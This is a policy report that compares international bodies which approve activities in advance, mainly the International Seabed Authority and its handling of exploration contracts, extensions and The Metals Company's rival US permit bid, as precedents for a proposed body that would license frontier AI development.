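# International bodies that license or approve activities in advance, and what they show about approving frontier AI

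## What international approval is and where its power comes from

A few activities need the consent of an international body before they may begin. The International Seabed Authority, whose members are 171 states and the European Union, must approve any company's plan to explore for metals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio and telecommunications, examines and records the frequencies that governments claim for planned satellites. The World Health Organization (WHO) vets vaccines and medicines before UN agencies buy them. Four treaties, on narcotic drugs, trade in wildlife, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and whaling, allow some activities only with a permit or an exemption from a ban. Researchers and campaigners have proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence, whose consent developers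 would need before building or releasing the most capable models. No such body exists yet, so these seven regimes are the closest thing to a test of the idea.

### Why states usually hold the licence

Permission normally comes from a state. National regulators license mines, medicines, reactors and radio transmitters, and they can call on police, courts and customs officers when someone ignores them. International organisations have no such forces of their own. Most write standards, host negotiations or send inspectors, and even those that regulate acknowledge the authority of states. The preamble to the ITU Constitution, for example, opens by "fully recognizing the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunication".

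Lawyers disagree about how far this has changed. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argued against an older view that international bodies merely help states to administer economic and social life. They argued that these bodies now administer large parts of it themselves. They wrote, however, that international decisions more often reach companies through national measures than bind them directly. Their examples of direct effect include the certification of emission-cutting projects under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism and the UN refugee agency's rulings on who is a refugee. By contrast, they described the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances as treaties that impose duties on states and then supervise how the states regulate private firms.

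The International Seabed Authority is unusual by comparison. It has called its own tasks "unique in the ranks of intergovernmental organizations" (International Seabed Authority, 2022). Even Bosco, Jaeckel and Singh, whose paper *Ready to Regulate?* is largely critical of the Authority, described its role as "unique, and in many ways unprecedented".

### Approval in advance, and three things that resemble it

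Approval in advance means that an activity needs an international body's consent, listing or registration before it starts. An organisation or treaty organ that gives such approval is an approval body. The requirement may be legal, as with seabed exploration, or only practical. WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) states that the organisation "is not a regulatory authority", and a manufacturer may sell a vaccine that WHO has not assessed wherever a national regulator allows it. But the manufacturer needs WHO's listing to sell to UN agencies, and for a firm whose market is poor countries, that may have much the same effect as a legal requirement.

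Standard-setting is a looser form of control. The Codex Alimentarius Commission adopts food safety standards, and national authorities apply them. Kingsbury and colleagues pointed out that World Trade Organization rules give these standards a quasi-mandatory effect, but exporters do not apply to the Commission for approval of individual shipments.

When an international body only inspects an activity after the fact, the state still decides whether to start it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, but a government does not need the agency's consent to build a power reactor. The government's own regulator licenses the plant. This model is especially popular with writers on AI. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, called the IAEA the most prominent example of a body that enforces standards or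 restrictions, and found that a significant part of the literature refers to some sort of "IAEA for AI".

Notification requires even less. *Critical registrations along the satellite lifecycle* (Glaude, Marchetti and O'Donnell, 2025) describes how satellites go through both a filing in advance and a notification afterwards. Before launch, the operator's government files the planned frequencies with the ITU. After launch, a state that has joined the Registration Convention must enter the satellite in a national registry and inform the UN as soon as practicable, while other states may inform the UN voluntarily. The UN register helps to establish whose satellite it was if one falls back to Earth, but it cannot prevent a launch because satellites are registered only afterwards.

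A quick way to tell approval from the other categories is to ask what happens if the international body never answers. Food exports, reactors and launches go ahead anyway. A seabed mining company has no lawful way to start under the treaty, and a satellite operator or vaccine maker can proceed only at a disadvantage. An approval body may also carry out inspections. WHO keeps inspecting factories after it has listed their products, and the Seabed Authority has a right to inspect mining installations.

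The ITU only just fits the definition. Alexandre Vallet, its head of space services, said in an interview that the ITU "does not approve single satellites or constellations, per se". He said it manages the coordination and recording of their frequencies, while member states issue the licences. But before a government brings a new satellite frequency into use, the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty, require it to negotiate with any other government whose systems the frequency is likely to affect. The ITU calls this principle "coordination before use". A government must therefore complete an international procedure in advance, and the registration at the end of it has legal value.

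### Four questions to ask of any approval body

1. Who applies? Manufacturers apply to WHO themselves. Only a government can file with the ITU, and a company that applies to the Seabed Authority needs a sponsoring state, which backs the application and must then supervise the company. Where a state stands between the company and the approval body, the body has a government to hold responsible, but it also depends on that government's diligence. The responsibility has limits, too. Under the treaty text in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), a sponsoring state is not liable for damage from its company's breach if it took "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance.

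2. Who decides? The Seabed Authority's Council, made up of 36 governments, rules on applications after an expert commission has reviewed them, and Bosco and colleagues reported that the Council regularly defers to the experts. At WHO the listing follows a scientific review, with laboratory tests and factory inspections where the type of product calls for them. The difference matters when the answer is no. Governments can bargain over a diplomatic refusal in a way that a manufacturer cannot bargain over a failed laboratory test.

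3. What happens to those who act without approval? The answer fixes the body's leverage, meaning whatever makes an applicant worse off acting without approval than with it. Leverage depends in turn on the outside option, which is a way to carry on the activity without the body's approval, such as a national permit or leaving the treaty. A body can have excellent procedures and still count for little if the outside option is good.

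4. What can the body see? Observability is how well outsiders can tell that the activity is taking place, and on what scale. Harmful radio interference is hard to keep secret, since the operator on the receiving end notices it. A falsified laboratory record takes more finding. The Seabed Authority's right of inspection covers every installation used for mining in its area, but it is of use only against installations that the Authority knows about.

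### Five sources of leverage

An international approval body has no police to enforce its decisions, so it has to rely on something the applicant wants or does not want to lose. The seven regimes use five sources of leverage.

- Legal title to a shared resource. The Law of the Sea Convention, as the International Seabed Authority reproduces it, vests all rights in the minerals of the international seabed in mankind as a whole, has the Authority act on mankind's behalf, and denies recognition to any claim made outside its rules. A company that mines without a contract therefore risks holding metal to which the treaty's members recognise no title.

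- Protection from interference. A frequency that the ITU has recorded with a favourable finding enjoys a right to international recognition, which means that other governments must take it into account when they assign frequencies of their own. An operator without that status can still transmit, but it has much less to invoke when somebody else's signal disrupts its service.

- Buyers who require approval. UN agencies, other international purchasers and many governments rely on WHO's list when they choose vaccines, medicines and tests, and the donor-funded part of this trade alone runs to billions of dollars a year. A manufacturer without a listing breaks no rule, but it shuts itself out of much of that market.

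- Control of cross-border trade. Governments that have agreed to stop any shipment without the right papers can make a permit necessary even though no international official ever sees the goods. The control works at the border, so it has little grip on goods that people produce and use within one country.

- Exemption from a ban. Where a treaty bans an activity, permission to do a limited amount of it is valuable because the lawful alternative is to stop. A government that has left the treaty, or never joined it, needs no exemption.

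Some of these sources of power depend more on respect for law than others. Legal title and exemptions come from a treaty, and a government outside the treaty can dispute the title and ignore the exemptions. Protection from interference and the demands of buyers work even on an applicant who cares nothing for international law, because a satellite operator wants a clear signal and a manufacturer wants the order. That probably makes them more reliable from day to day, but it also makes them narrower. WHO has leverage only where buyers ask for its listing, and a company that sells only in countries with strong regulators of their own has little need of it.

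### The seven regimes compared

An asterisk in the table marks each regime where the international body does not itself issue the permit that the company, trader or whaler needs.

| Regime | Founding instrument | Who decides | Main leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, with its 1994 implementing agreement | Council of the International Seabed Authority, after review by its Legal and Technical Commission | Legal title to a shared resource |
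| Spectrum* | ITU Constitution and Convention, with the Radio Regulations | ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau examines and records frequencies; affected governments negotiate; national governments license | Protection from interference |
| Health products* | No treaty of its own; a WHO programme launched in 1987 | WHO assesses and lists products; national regulators authorise their use | Buyers who require approval |
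| Narcotic drugs* | Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs | National authorities issue import and export permits; the International Narcotics Control Board reviews each country's estimated needs | Control of cross-border trade |
| Wildlife* | CITES | Member states jointly list species; national authorities issue trade permits | Control of cross-border trade |
| Ozone-depleting substances* | Montreal Protocol | Member states jointly grant exemptions to a government, which authorises its own firms | Exemption from a ban |
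| Whaling* | International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling | International Whaling Commission sets catch limits; national governments issue permits, including those for scientific whaling | Exemption from a ban |

Of the seven regimes, only the Seabed Authority issues the permit itself, as a contract, and even there a company cannot apply unless a state sponsors it. A proposal for an international body that licenses companies directly therefore has one close precedent in this group.

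International approval can carry weight even where a national permit is still required. A medicine on WHO's list still needs authorisation from the regulator of each country where people will use it, as Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* noted. But according to WHO, 70% of countries have inadequate or weak systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines, and it gives national regulators its full assessment and inspection reports to help them register listed products. In many of those countries, regulators presumably rely mainly on WHO's assessment when they decide whether to grant the permit.

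Kingsbury and colleagues went further and argued that the formal need for national implementation no longer gives states "meaningful independence" from international decisions. That seems too strong for whaling or the seabed, where a determined government can issue its own permit and accept the consequences. A national permit looks like a formality when the government lacks the capacity or the motive to decide differently, but a government that has both can use its permit as an alternative to international approval.

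### The proposal for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A training run is the computation, usually on thousands of specialised chips, that produces an AI model. Under the proposal, a developer would need an international body's consent before starting a frontier training run, before releasing the resulting model, or both. This is a much stronger power than most international work on AI involves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats setting safety standards and issuing licences as separate functions, and a body could set standards for years without issuing licences. Among the 49 proposals for new institutions reviewed in *International AI Institutions*, one from the campaign group PauseAI explicitly calls for approval in advance, with an agency that would have to clear deployments of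 AI systems and new training runs above a certain size. Before training, the body could judge only a plan, as the Seabed Authority does, whereas before release it would have a finished model to test, as WHO has a finished vaccine.

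## How the International Seabed Authority approves exploration

The International Seabed Authority can license companies because states agreed, before anyone had mined the deep seabed commercially, that none of them could own it. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be "the common heritage of mankind", according to the preamble in the Authority's consolidated text. Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention made that principle binding on the states that joined and set up the Authority to apply it.

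Developed countries objected to the original Part XI. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), a second treaty, addressed their objections and prevails wherever it conflicts with the Convention. It freed governments from having to pay for the first mine of the Enterprise, the Authority's planned mining company, and dropped the Convention's limits on seabed production and its rules on handing over technology.

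For approvals, the important change was to the voting rules. The Agreement sorts members of the Authority's 36-seat Council into groups called chambers, including one of four large consumers or importers of the metals concerned and one of four large investors in seabed mining. An ordinary decision of substance needs a two-thirds majority, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three importing countries can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. The Agreement also reserves a seat for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force, the United States, if it joins. The United States has signed the Agreement but has ratified neither it nor the Convention. Britain joined both on 25 July 1997.

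### From application to contract

Fifteen years later, Britain's membership allowed UK Seabed Resources, a new subsidiary of Lockheed Martin's British arm, to apply for a contract. Lockheed Martin, an American defence firm, had experience of seabed mining projects in the 1970s and 1980s. The subsidiary wanted to explore the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific for polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The International Seabed Authority's *Report and recommendations of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2012) records the application's progress almost day by day.

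Britain was the sponsoring state. On 11 May 2012 Vincent Cable, the British business secretary, issued a certificate in which Britain accepted responsibility for the company's activities. Britain had also granted the company a national exploration licence, but it would take effect only when the company signed a contract with the Authority. The Authority received the application on 23 May, and the company paid a fee of $250,000.

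The company also had to offer about twice as much seabed as it would get. It proposed two adjoining areas, part A of 58,280 square kilometres and part B of 58,620, which were supposed to have the same estimated commercial value. The Authority chooses one part to keep as a "reserved area", for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant explores the other. A company that divides its area unfairly therefore risks losing the better part. The Authority's experts recommended keeping part A, where the seabed was smoother and the nodules slightly more abundant, at 13.72 kilograms per square metre against 13.45.

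Those experts form the Legal and Technical Commission. The Council elects them, but they serve in a personal capacity. After a presentation by the company and British officials, they considered the application in closed meetings on 9, 10, 13 and 17 July and sent the company written questions. They had to decide whether the company had the money and skill to do the work, and whether its plan would protect human health and the marine environment and keep installations out of major shipping lanes and fishing grounds. Because the company was too new to have its own accounts, it supplied a pro forma balance sheet and three years of its parent's audited accounts. Its preliminary environmental assessment covered the first five years, when it planned only to survey with instruments and take very small samples.

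Under the exploration regulations, the Commission "shall recommend approval" of a plan that passes these tests, so it has no discretion to refuse. It recommended approval in this case, and the Council approved the plan on 26 July 2012, 64 days after the application arrived (International Seabed Authority, *Decision of the Council relating to a request for approval*, 2012). The contract came into force on 8 February 2013 and runs for the standard term of 15 years.

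The Council decided four other applications on the same day, also after about two months. South Korea had applied on 21 May, a French research institute on 23 May, Marawa, a company sponsored by Kiribati, on 30 May, and the Belgian company G-TEC on 31 May. Signing the contracts took longer. G-TEC's came into force in under six months, but Marawa's took two and a half years. UK Seabed Resources also waited longer for approval of a second area. It applied on the day its first contract began, and the International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to an application for the approval* (2014) followed more than 17 months later.

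### What it takes to say no

Once the Commission recommends a plan of work, the Council usually approves it. Paragraph 11 of section 3 of the 1994 Agreement's annex requires the Council to approve any recommended plan unless it votes to reject it. A rejection needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of those present and voting in each chamber. If the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

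| Chamber | Members | Votes needed to reject, if all vote |
|---|---|---|
| Major consumers or importers of the metals | 4 | 3 |
| Major investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the metals from mines on land | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states elected for special interests or by region | Varies | More than half |
| Whole Council | 36 | 24 |

(The fourth chamber varies in size because developed countries that hold regional seats belong to no chamber. They count only towards the total.)

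If all 36 members vote, a rejection therefore needs 24 votes, including a majority in each chamber. Any 13 supporters can save a plan. Two are enough if they sit in the same four-member chamber, because a two-to-two tie is not a majority. In principle, 34 countries could vote against a plan without rejecting it. The investors' chamber matters most, since its members are the countries most likely to have contracts of their own to protect. Absences lower the number of votes needed, to 22 if 33 members vote, but the chamber rule still applies.

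If the Commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, the Council may still approve the plan, but the burden shifts to supporters, who need a two-thirds majority that no chamber opposes. The Commission therefore has great influence over the outcome. It usually works by consensus but can decide by a simple majority. When some governments worried that a company might apply to mine before the Authority had adopted mining rules, one proposal was to make approval harder by stopping the Commission from making any recommendation. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) described several ways the Council could give that instruction.

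During the pandemic, the Council also used silence in a different way, to adopt decisions without meeting. Bangladesh's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a plan of work from Blue Minerals Jamaica among the decisions taken under this "silence procedure". According to DSM Observer's *ISA Council approves Blue Minerals Jamaica Limited's plan of work for exploration* (2020), the company applied on 4 June 2020 and received approval on 10 December, so the case was hardly rushed.

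### The record so far

The Authority has never refused an application to explore. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Functions, working practices and anticipated programme of work* (2023), the Commission had considered 32 applications by January 2023, and 31 had led to contracts. The Commission made no recommendation for or against the other, a 2021 application from Circular Metals Tuvalu.

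As of June 2026, the International Seabed Authority counted 31 contracts with 21 contractors, none of them for commercial mining. Brazil's only contract ended in June 2022, when Brazil withdrew its sponsorship, and the Authority has since added a contract for polymetallic sulphides, the metal-rich deposits that form around hot springs on the seabed. Seven of the 31 contracts are little evidence of the Authority's judgement, because they went to "pioneer" investors that had registered before the Convention came into force, and the 1994 Agreement treated their plans as already approved. That leaves 24 approvals and no refusals.

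Weak or awkward applications have tended to stall. Companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga applied in 2008, but their applications were put on hold. Their contracts came into force only in July 2011 and January 2012, after a tribunal had clarified what sponsoring states must do. India applied to explore for metal-rich crusts in the Indian Ocean, but Sri Lanka claims the same seabed, and India still has no contract for crusts.

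The latest application is from Impossible Metals Bahrain, which Bahrain sponsors. The Commission reviewed it in March 2026 and sent questions. The company answered in May, but in June it reported material changes to its application, including a share transfer, and asked for some months to resolve them. The Commission then deferred the case to its next session, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026). Campaigners at the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition want the Authority to reject the application.

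A delay of this kind can keep a doubtful company from exploring the seabed for years, so the absence of refusals does not mean that every applicant gets what it wants. But the applicant can return with a better application, and the Authority never has to say that a plan was unacceptable.

### Extensions

The 1994 Agreement expects a contractor to apply for permission to mine when its 15 years run out. It may instead ask for extensions of up to five years each. The Council must grant one on either of two grounds:

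- The contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan of work but, for reasons beyond its control, could not finish preparing to mine.
- The prevailing economic circumstances do not justify moving on to mining.

The Commission is bound by the same test. If it finds that a contractor meets either criterion, it must recommend approval.

The test is currently easy to pass because the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining, and contractors can hardly complete their preparations without them. Governments are still negotiating the rules, although in 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gives the Council two years to finish them. All the contractors whose requests the Commission reviewed in July 2026 cited the missing rules as a reason for needing more time.

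On 18 March 2026 the Council approved extensions to six exploration contracts at a single meeting, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Statement of the President on the work of the Council* (2026). All six contracts dated from 2001, and the Council had already extended each of them twice. They began with 15-year terms and are now set to run for 30 years.

Three more extensions followed in July, and the one for Nauru Ocean Resources was contentious. The contractor is a subsidiary of The Metals Company, whose American arm has sought a US permit to mine outside the Authority's system, and the Authority was looking into whether the contractor had met its obligations. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that many delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from that inquiry. France, Germany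 and others accepted the extension on the understanding that it would not limit any later action. Costa Rica and Chile argued that a contractor's history of compliance should count in such decisions, and Greenpeace questioned whether the company had acted in good faith. The Council approved the extension.

Costa Rica and Chile have a point under the first ground for an extension, which explicitly requires good faith, but the second ground does not mention it. A contractor with a poor record could apparently still claim an extension because metal prices were low, and the Authority would address that record in a separate compliance procedure.

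### What a sponsoring state must do

On 1 February 2011, before the Nauru and Tonga contracts, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in an advisory opinion that a sponsoring state has a duty of due diligence. The state must use adequate means and its best efforts to make the company it sponsors comply, but it does not have to guarantee that the company will. A state that meets this duty is not liable for damage the company causes, so a victim may be left with a claim against a company that cannot pay.

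Due diligence requires the sponsoring state to adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures, and to help the Authority monitor the contractor. Signing a certificate is not enough, and neither is a private agreement with the company. *Incorporating transparency into the governance of deep-seabed mining in the Area* (Ardron, Ruhl and Jones) quotes the Chamber's objection that such an agreement would "lack transparency", because outsiders could not easily verify that the state had met its obligations. The Chamber also applied the same general standard to rich and poor sponsors, so that companies would gain nothing by looking for the laxest government. UK Seabed Resources cited the opinion in its application and pointed to British legislation from 1981 and 1984, which was older than the Authority.

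Governments have found it harder to agree on which companies a state may sponsor. A company must have the nationality of its sponsoring state or be "effectively controlled" by that state or its nationals. Control can be read legally, as belonging to the state where the company is registered and whose laws it must follow, or economically, as belonging to whoever owns and finances the company. Britain took the legal view in 2012, when it certified that UK Seabed Resources was under its effective control on the grounds that the company had its registration and office in Britain, had a chief executive who was a British national and resident, and needed a British licence. On the economic view, control would lie with Lockheed Martin, and so with the United States, which has not joined the Convention and has no seat on the Council.

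The test for effective control matters more in the reserved areas, which the Convention sets aside for developing countries. Seven of the 19 nodule contracts in force in January 2023 covered reserved seabed that earlier applicants had given up, and Nauru Ocean Resources held one of the seven. If ownership were the test, some of this seabed would appear to have passed to foreign companies with a local subsidiary. In 2011 the Council asked the Commission to analyse effective control. The Commission still listed the question as unfinished in 2023, and in July 2026 the Netherlands was asking for a standard on it before the Council considers any plan to mine.

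### Closed meetings and early contracts

The Commission meets in private, which matters because its recommendation all but settles an application. Closed meetings are the default under its rules, though it must consider opening discussions of general interest. Governments on the Council hesitated over the rule on private meetings. They approved most of the Commission's procedures in August 1999 but accepted this rule only in July 2000, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council of the Authority concerning the Rules of Procedure* (2000). By 2023 the Commission had held open meetings only in 2003, 2004 and 2016.

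Ardron and colleagues compared the Authority's practices with 14 standards from mining, finance and environmental law, and found that it needed to consider improvements in all six areas they examined. Their recommendations included publishing contractors' annual reports and giving outsiders access to meetings. They argued that without such information, the public cannot tell whether a contractor is meeting its obligations. The Authority's Assembly, in which every member has a seat, also encouraged the Commission to hold more open meetings. After a long discussion in March 2018, the Commission decided to keep its existing practice of holding open meetings only on matters of general interest that involved no confidential information.

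The Authority responds that the Commission and then the Council review each application, and that the Council's review is much more open. It streams the Council's public sessions live and admits 119 observers, including 59 non-governmental organisations. This response would be stronger if the Council were free to decide each case afresh. Observers mostly watch governments receive the Commission's recommendation, which the voting rule makes very hard to overturn.

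Confidentiality is a more serious defence of closed meetings, because survey data are worth money and members of the Commission must promise not to disclose them. Yet the Commission's report on UK Seabed Resources gave the site's coordinates, its nodule densities and the range of its nickel content. If the Commission can publish that much afterwards, it could probably open more of its discussions and close only the sensitive parts.

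Critics also object that the Authority licenses exploration first and plans for the environment later, and the dates support this. It adopted its first regional environmental plan, for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in 2012, when nine exploration contracts were already in force there. The first contract in the north-west Pacific dates from January 2014, but the Commission did not agree to release a draft plan for consultation until July 2026. The Indian Ocean has had a contractor since 2002, and a further workshop on its plan is due in 2027.

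The Authority can point out that exploration is not mining and that much of what is known about these places comes from contractors. By its own figures, contractors have spent about $376 million on environmental studies since 2001, and it warns that a moratorium could discourage such work. This is a fair defence of early surveys, since a regional plan needs data. But an exploration contract also gives the holder preference and priority if it later applies to mine the same area. By the time a regional plan is ready, companies may already hold that priority for seabed the plan would have protected.

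## What the Seabed Authority can do about breaches and rival national permits

An exploration contract runs for 15 years or more, so the Authority needs ways to deal with a contractor that breaks its terms. Most of the Authority's information comes from the contractors. Each one files an annual report, and the Legal and Technical Commission reads these reports and sends the contractors questions. Every five years, the Authority reviews each contractor's progress more fully.

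A July 2026 note from the International Seabed Authority sets out a year-long procedure for contractors that cause concern. The Commission identifies them in July and sends them questions. It reads the replies the following March and asks again if they are unsatisfactory. If it still has no satisfactory answer by July, it may name the contractor to the Council and list its failings. The Secretary-General, who heads the Authority's staff, can also write to the sponsoring state and ask for a meeting.

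On paper, the Authority can also impose heavier penalties. Article 18 of the Convention's Annex III lets it suspend or terminate a contract if the contractor, despite warnings, has committed "serious, persistent and wilful violations" of the contract's fundamental terms and the seabed rules, or has defied a final, binding ruling in a dispute. For lesser breaches, or instead of termination, the Authority may impose a fine in proportion to the breach. Except in an emergency, it cannot enforce any of these penalties until the contractor has had a reasonable chance to go to court. A company that spends too little on exploration is therefore unlikely to lose its contract, and a company that challenges a penalty in court can delay it until the case ends.

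### What the 2026 review found

In July 2026 the Commission considered 30 annual reports on contractors' work in 2025. It found that most contractors had broadly kept to their plans, but a significant number had spent much less than they projected. Many of those blamed the lack of rules for commercial mining. Some contractors withheld data because they considered it confidential, claimed intellectual property in it or wanted to publish it in a journal first. The Commission reminded them that the regulations already provide for the handling of confidential data. Others described the coming year's work so vaguely that the Commission could not tell what they would do or where.

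A year earlier, the Commission had singled out nine contractors for attention. One satisfied the Commission in March 2026, and seven more did in July, after a second round of questions. The Commission could not review the ninth contractor's answers because of a lawsuit against the Authority.

The Commission had also named the holders of four other contracts in July 2025. UK Seabed Resources holds two of them and the Cook Islands Investment Corporation holds one, and both companies have since made adjustments. The fourth holder, Marawa, is sponsored by Kiribati and is still looking for a "strategic partner" more than a decade after its contract began. Questions and publicity seem to work on companies that have the means to improve and want to stay on good terms with the Authority, but they do little when a company cannot do the work alone.

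The Council's response was mild. In the International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026), it noted the withheld data "with concern", repeated that contractors must report completely, and asked for the naming to continue, but it fined nobody.

### The Metals Company's two routes

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has been a much harder test of these tools. Two of its subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, hold exploration contracts with the Authority. In March 2025, late in a Council meeting, delegates learned that a third subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, intended to apply to the United States for permission to mine. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, responded that a country that went ahead with seabed mining on its own would break international law.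 In April, President Trump signed an executive order to promote American seabed mining, including in international waters.

The company applied under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), Congress meant the Act to govern American companies only until a treaty regulated mining in international waters. The Law of the Sea Convention took effect in 1994 without the United States, so the Act is still in use. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues exploration licences and the "commercial recovery permits" that allow mining.

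In July 2025 the American subsidiary applied for two exploration licences, and the Authority's Council opened an inquiry. The Council asked the Commission to look for contractors that might be breaching their duty to act within the Convention's legal framework, whether directly or indirectly. The two procedures then ran side by side, and they almost collided in January 2026:

- On 15 January the Secretary-General wrote to 21 contractors to ask about any incidents that could lead to a breach. All of them replied that there were none, although two called the request unlawful.
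- On 19 January the Authority received Nauru Ocean Resources' application to extend its exploration contract.
- On 22 January the American subsidiary asked NOAA for a combined exploration licence and mining permit.

In March the Commission sent three further questions to two contractors, which it did not name, and gave them until 31 May to reply, but it received no answers. On 5 June Nauru Ocean Resources took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). Tonga Offshore Mining brought a parallel case. Both subsidiaries argued that the inquiry was unfair and asked the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend it. On 29 June the Chamber's president told both sides not to hinder any order the Chamber might make, and the Commission, on legal advice, stopped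 work on the inquiry.

The Chamber issued provisional orders on 18 July. *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) points out that the Chamber did not suspend the inquiry, but it did impose safeguards. The main one is that the Authority must respect due process in both the inquiry and the contract extension (ITLOS, *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority*, 2026). The Authority must also explain the inquiry's procedures to the companies, and both sides must avoid aggravating the dispute. Gerard Barron, the company's chief executive, welcomed the orders as proof that courts can hold the Authority to account. The Authority stressed that the orders did not prejudge the merits.

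Two days later, the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' contract by five years. On 24 July it set a new timetable for the inquiry. The Commission has until the end of the first part of the Authority's 2027 session to explain its questions, and the contractors have until the end of the second part to answer them. So the Council could still be waiting for answers two years after it opened the inquiry.

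### What the US ocean agency has decided

NOAA has moved faster, but by early December 2026 it had not announced a licence or a permit for the company. An application must pass a check for full compliance with the Act and then be certified. After that, NOAA drafts an environmental impact statement and licence conditions, takes public comments and makes a final decision.

The company's applications are at different stages. According to The Metals Company's *NOAA Certifies TMC USA’s USA B Exploration License Application* (2026), NOAA had by 28 May certified an application to explore USA-B, an area of about 122,000 square kilometres. The combined application to explore and mine another area, USA-A, passed the compliance check on 28 April. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported on 9 November that the company expected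 a decision on the licence and permit by mid-December. However, NOAA would decide only on certification, with the final environmental review and more public comment to follow, according to Hupp's (2026) account of the company's earnings call three days later, *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations*.

Other companies are taking the same route. Vancouver-based Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced on 4 December that its application for an exploration licence had passed NOAA's compliance check.

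### Who may license mining in international waters

The Authority and most of its members hold that the Authority has exclusive control over mining in the international seabed. On this view, a national permit cannot give anyone a right to the minerals, because the Convention vests those rights in mankind as a whole. France, Spain and others told the Council in July 2026 that any unilateral mining falls outside international law.

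The United States answers that it never joined the Convention and that a treaty binds only its parties. The 1980 Act treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, which a country may exercise with reasonable regard for the interests of others. It claims no American sovereignty over the seabed and regulates only what American citizens and companies do there. The Metals Company also denies that the Authority's mandate is exclusive. American officials told the Council in July that they had approved no applications. This was true, because certification is only a step towards a licence.

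If the ban on appropriating the seabed has become customary international law, it can bind countries that never signed the treaty, although a country that objected persistently while the custom was forming may escape it. The Secretary-General proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber whether the ban has become custom, along with questions about whether members must refuse to recognise rights to minerals mined outside the system. At the end of July, the Authority's Assembly failed to agree on a request for an opinion. Many governments supported the idea in principle but wanted more time to settle the wording, and Antigua and Barbuda warned that an overly narrow opinion could weaken the Authority.

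Even if the United States won this point completely, the case against the subsidiaries would remain unsettled, because Nauru and Tonga belong to the Authority and their companies signed contracts with it. It is harder to decide whether a contractor is responsible for what its sister company does. Greenpeace (2026) argued in a briefing that the three subsidiaries are legally distinct but that a few people run them as one group with one strategy. It also told the Council that the subsidiaries had collected data under their contracts with the Authority and that this data informed the American application. The second argument seems stronger because it concerns what the contractors themselves did. Common management might explain why a breach happened, but it does not show that Nauru Ocean Resources broke its contract.

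### Why the Council extended the contract anyway

Many Council members wanted to keep the extension apart from the inquiry because they had not yet found anyone in breach. The extension criteria do not depend on the inquiry, and the Commission had recommended approval. Mexico argued that separating the two decisions made the law more certain. The African Group said an extension should not suggest the inquiry was over, and that the inquiry should not serve as proof of a breach in other decisions. The Chamber's order gave members another reason for caution, because refusing the extension two days later over an unproven allegation would have made the company's case much stronger.

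The Council therefore declared that its extensions were "strictly without prejudice" to the inquiry's findings and to any later action. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace still called the decision a "dangerous precedent for both the deep sea and the rule of law", in a statement that Mongabay quoted. Greenpeace had warned the Council that companies might take a lack of consequences as permission to mine unilaterally.

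On the narrow legal question, the Council was probably right, since due process means little if an accusation is enough to end a contract. But Greenpeace has a point about incentives. The mining group has kept its exclusive exploration rights under the Authority while its American subsidiary seeks permits for many of the same areas, and so far it has faced no penalty for doing both.

### How a US permit weakens the Authority's sanctions

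A US permit would weaken most of the Authority's sanctions, because a contractor would have less to lose. Bad publicity in Kingston, where the Authority meets, matters less to a company whose investors are watching the US government. A fine matters less if the company can give up its contract. The Authority's members would regard termination as ending the contractor's exclusive rights, but the American subsidiary could still mine the same seabed under American law. The Authority would also lose much of its influence over the company, which would no longer owe it annual reports or the contract's other duties.

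How useful a rival permit is to a miner depends on which country issues it. A miner with a permit from a small country with no metals industry would still have to find somewhere to sell. The United States can offer title under its own law, a large market and possibly public money, and the company wants public money for a processing plant in Brownsville, Texas. The United States also doesn't have to leave a treaty first, whereas Japan had to leave the whaling convention.

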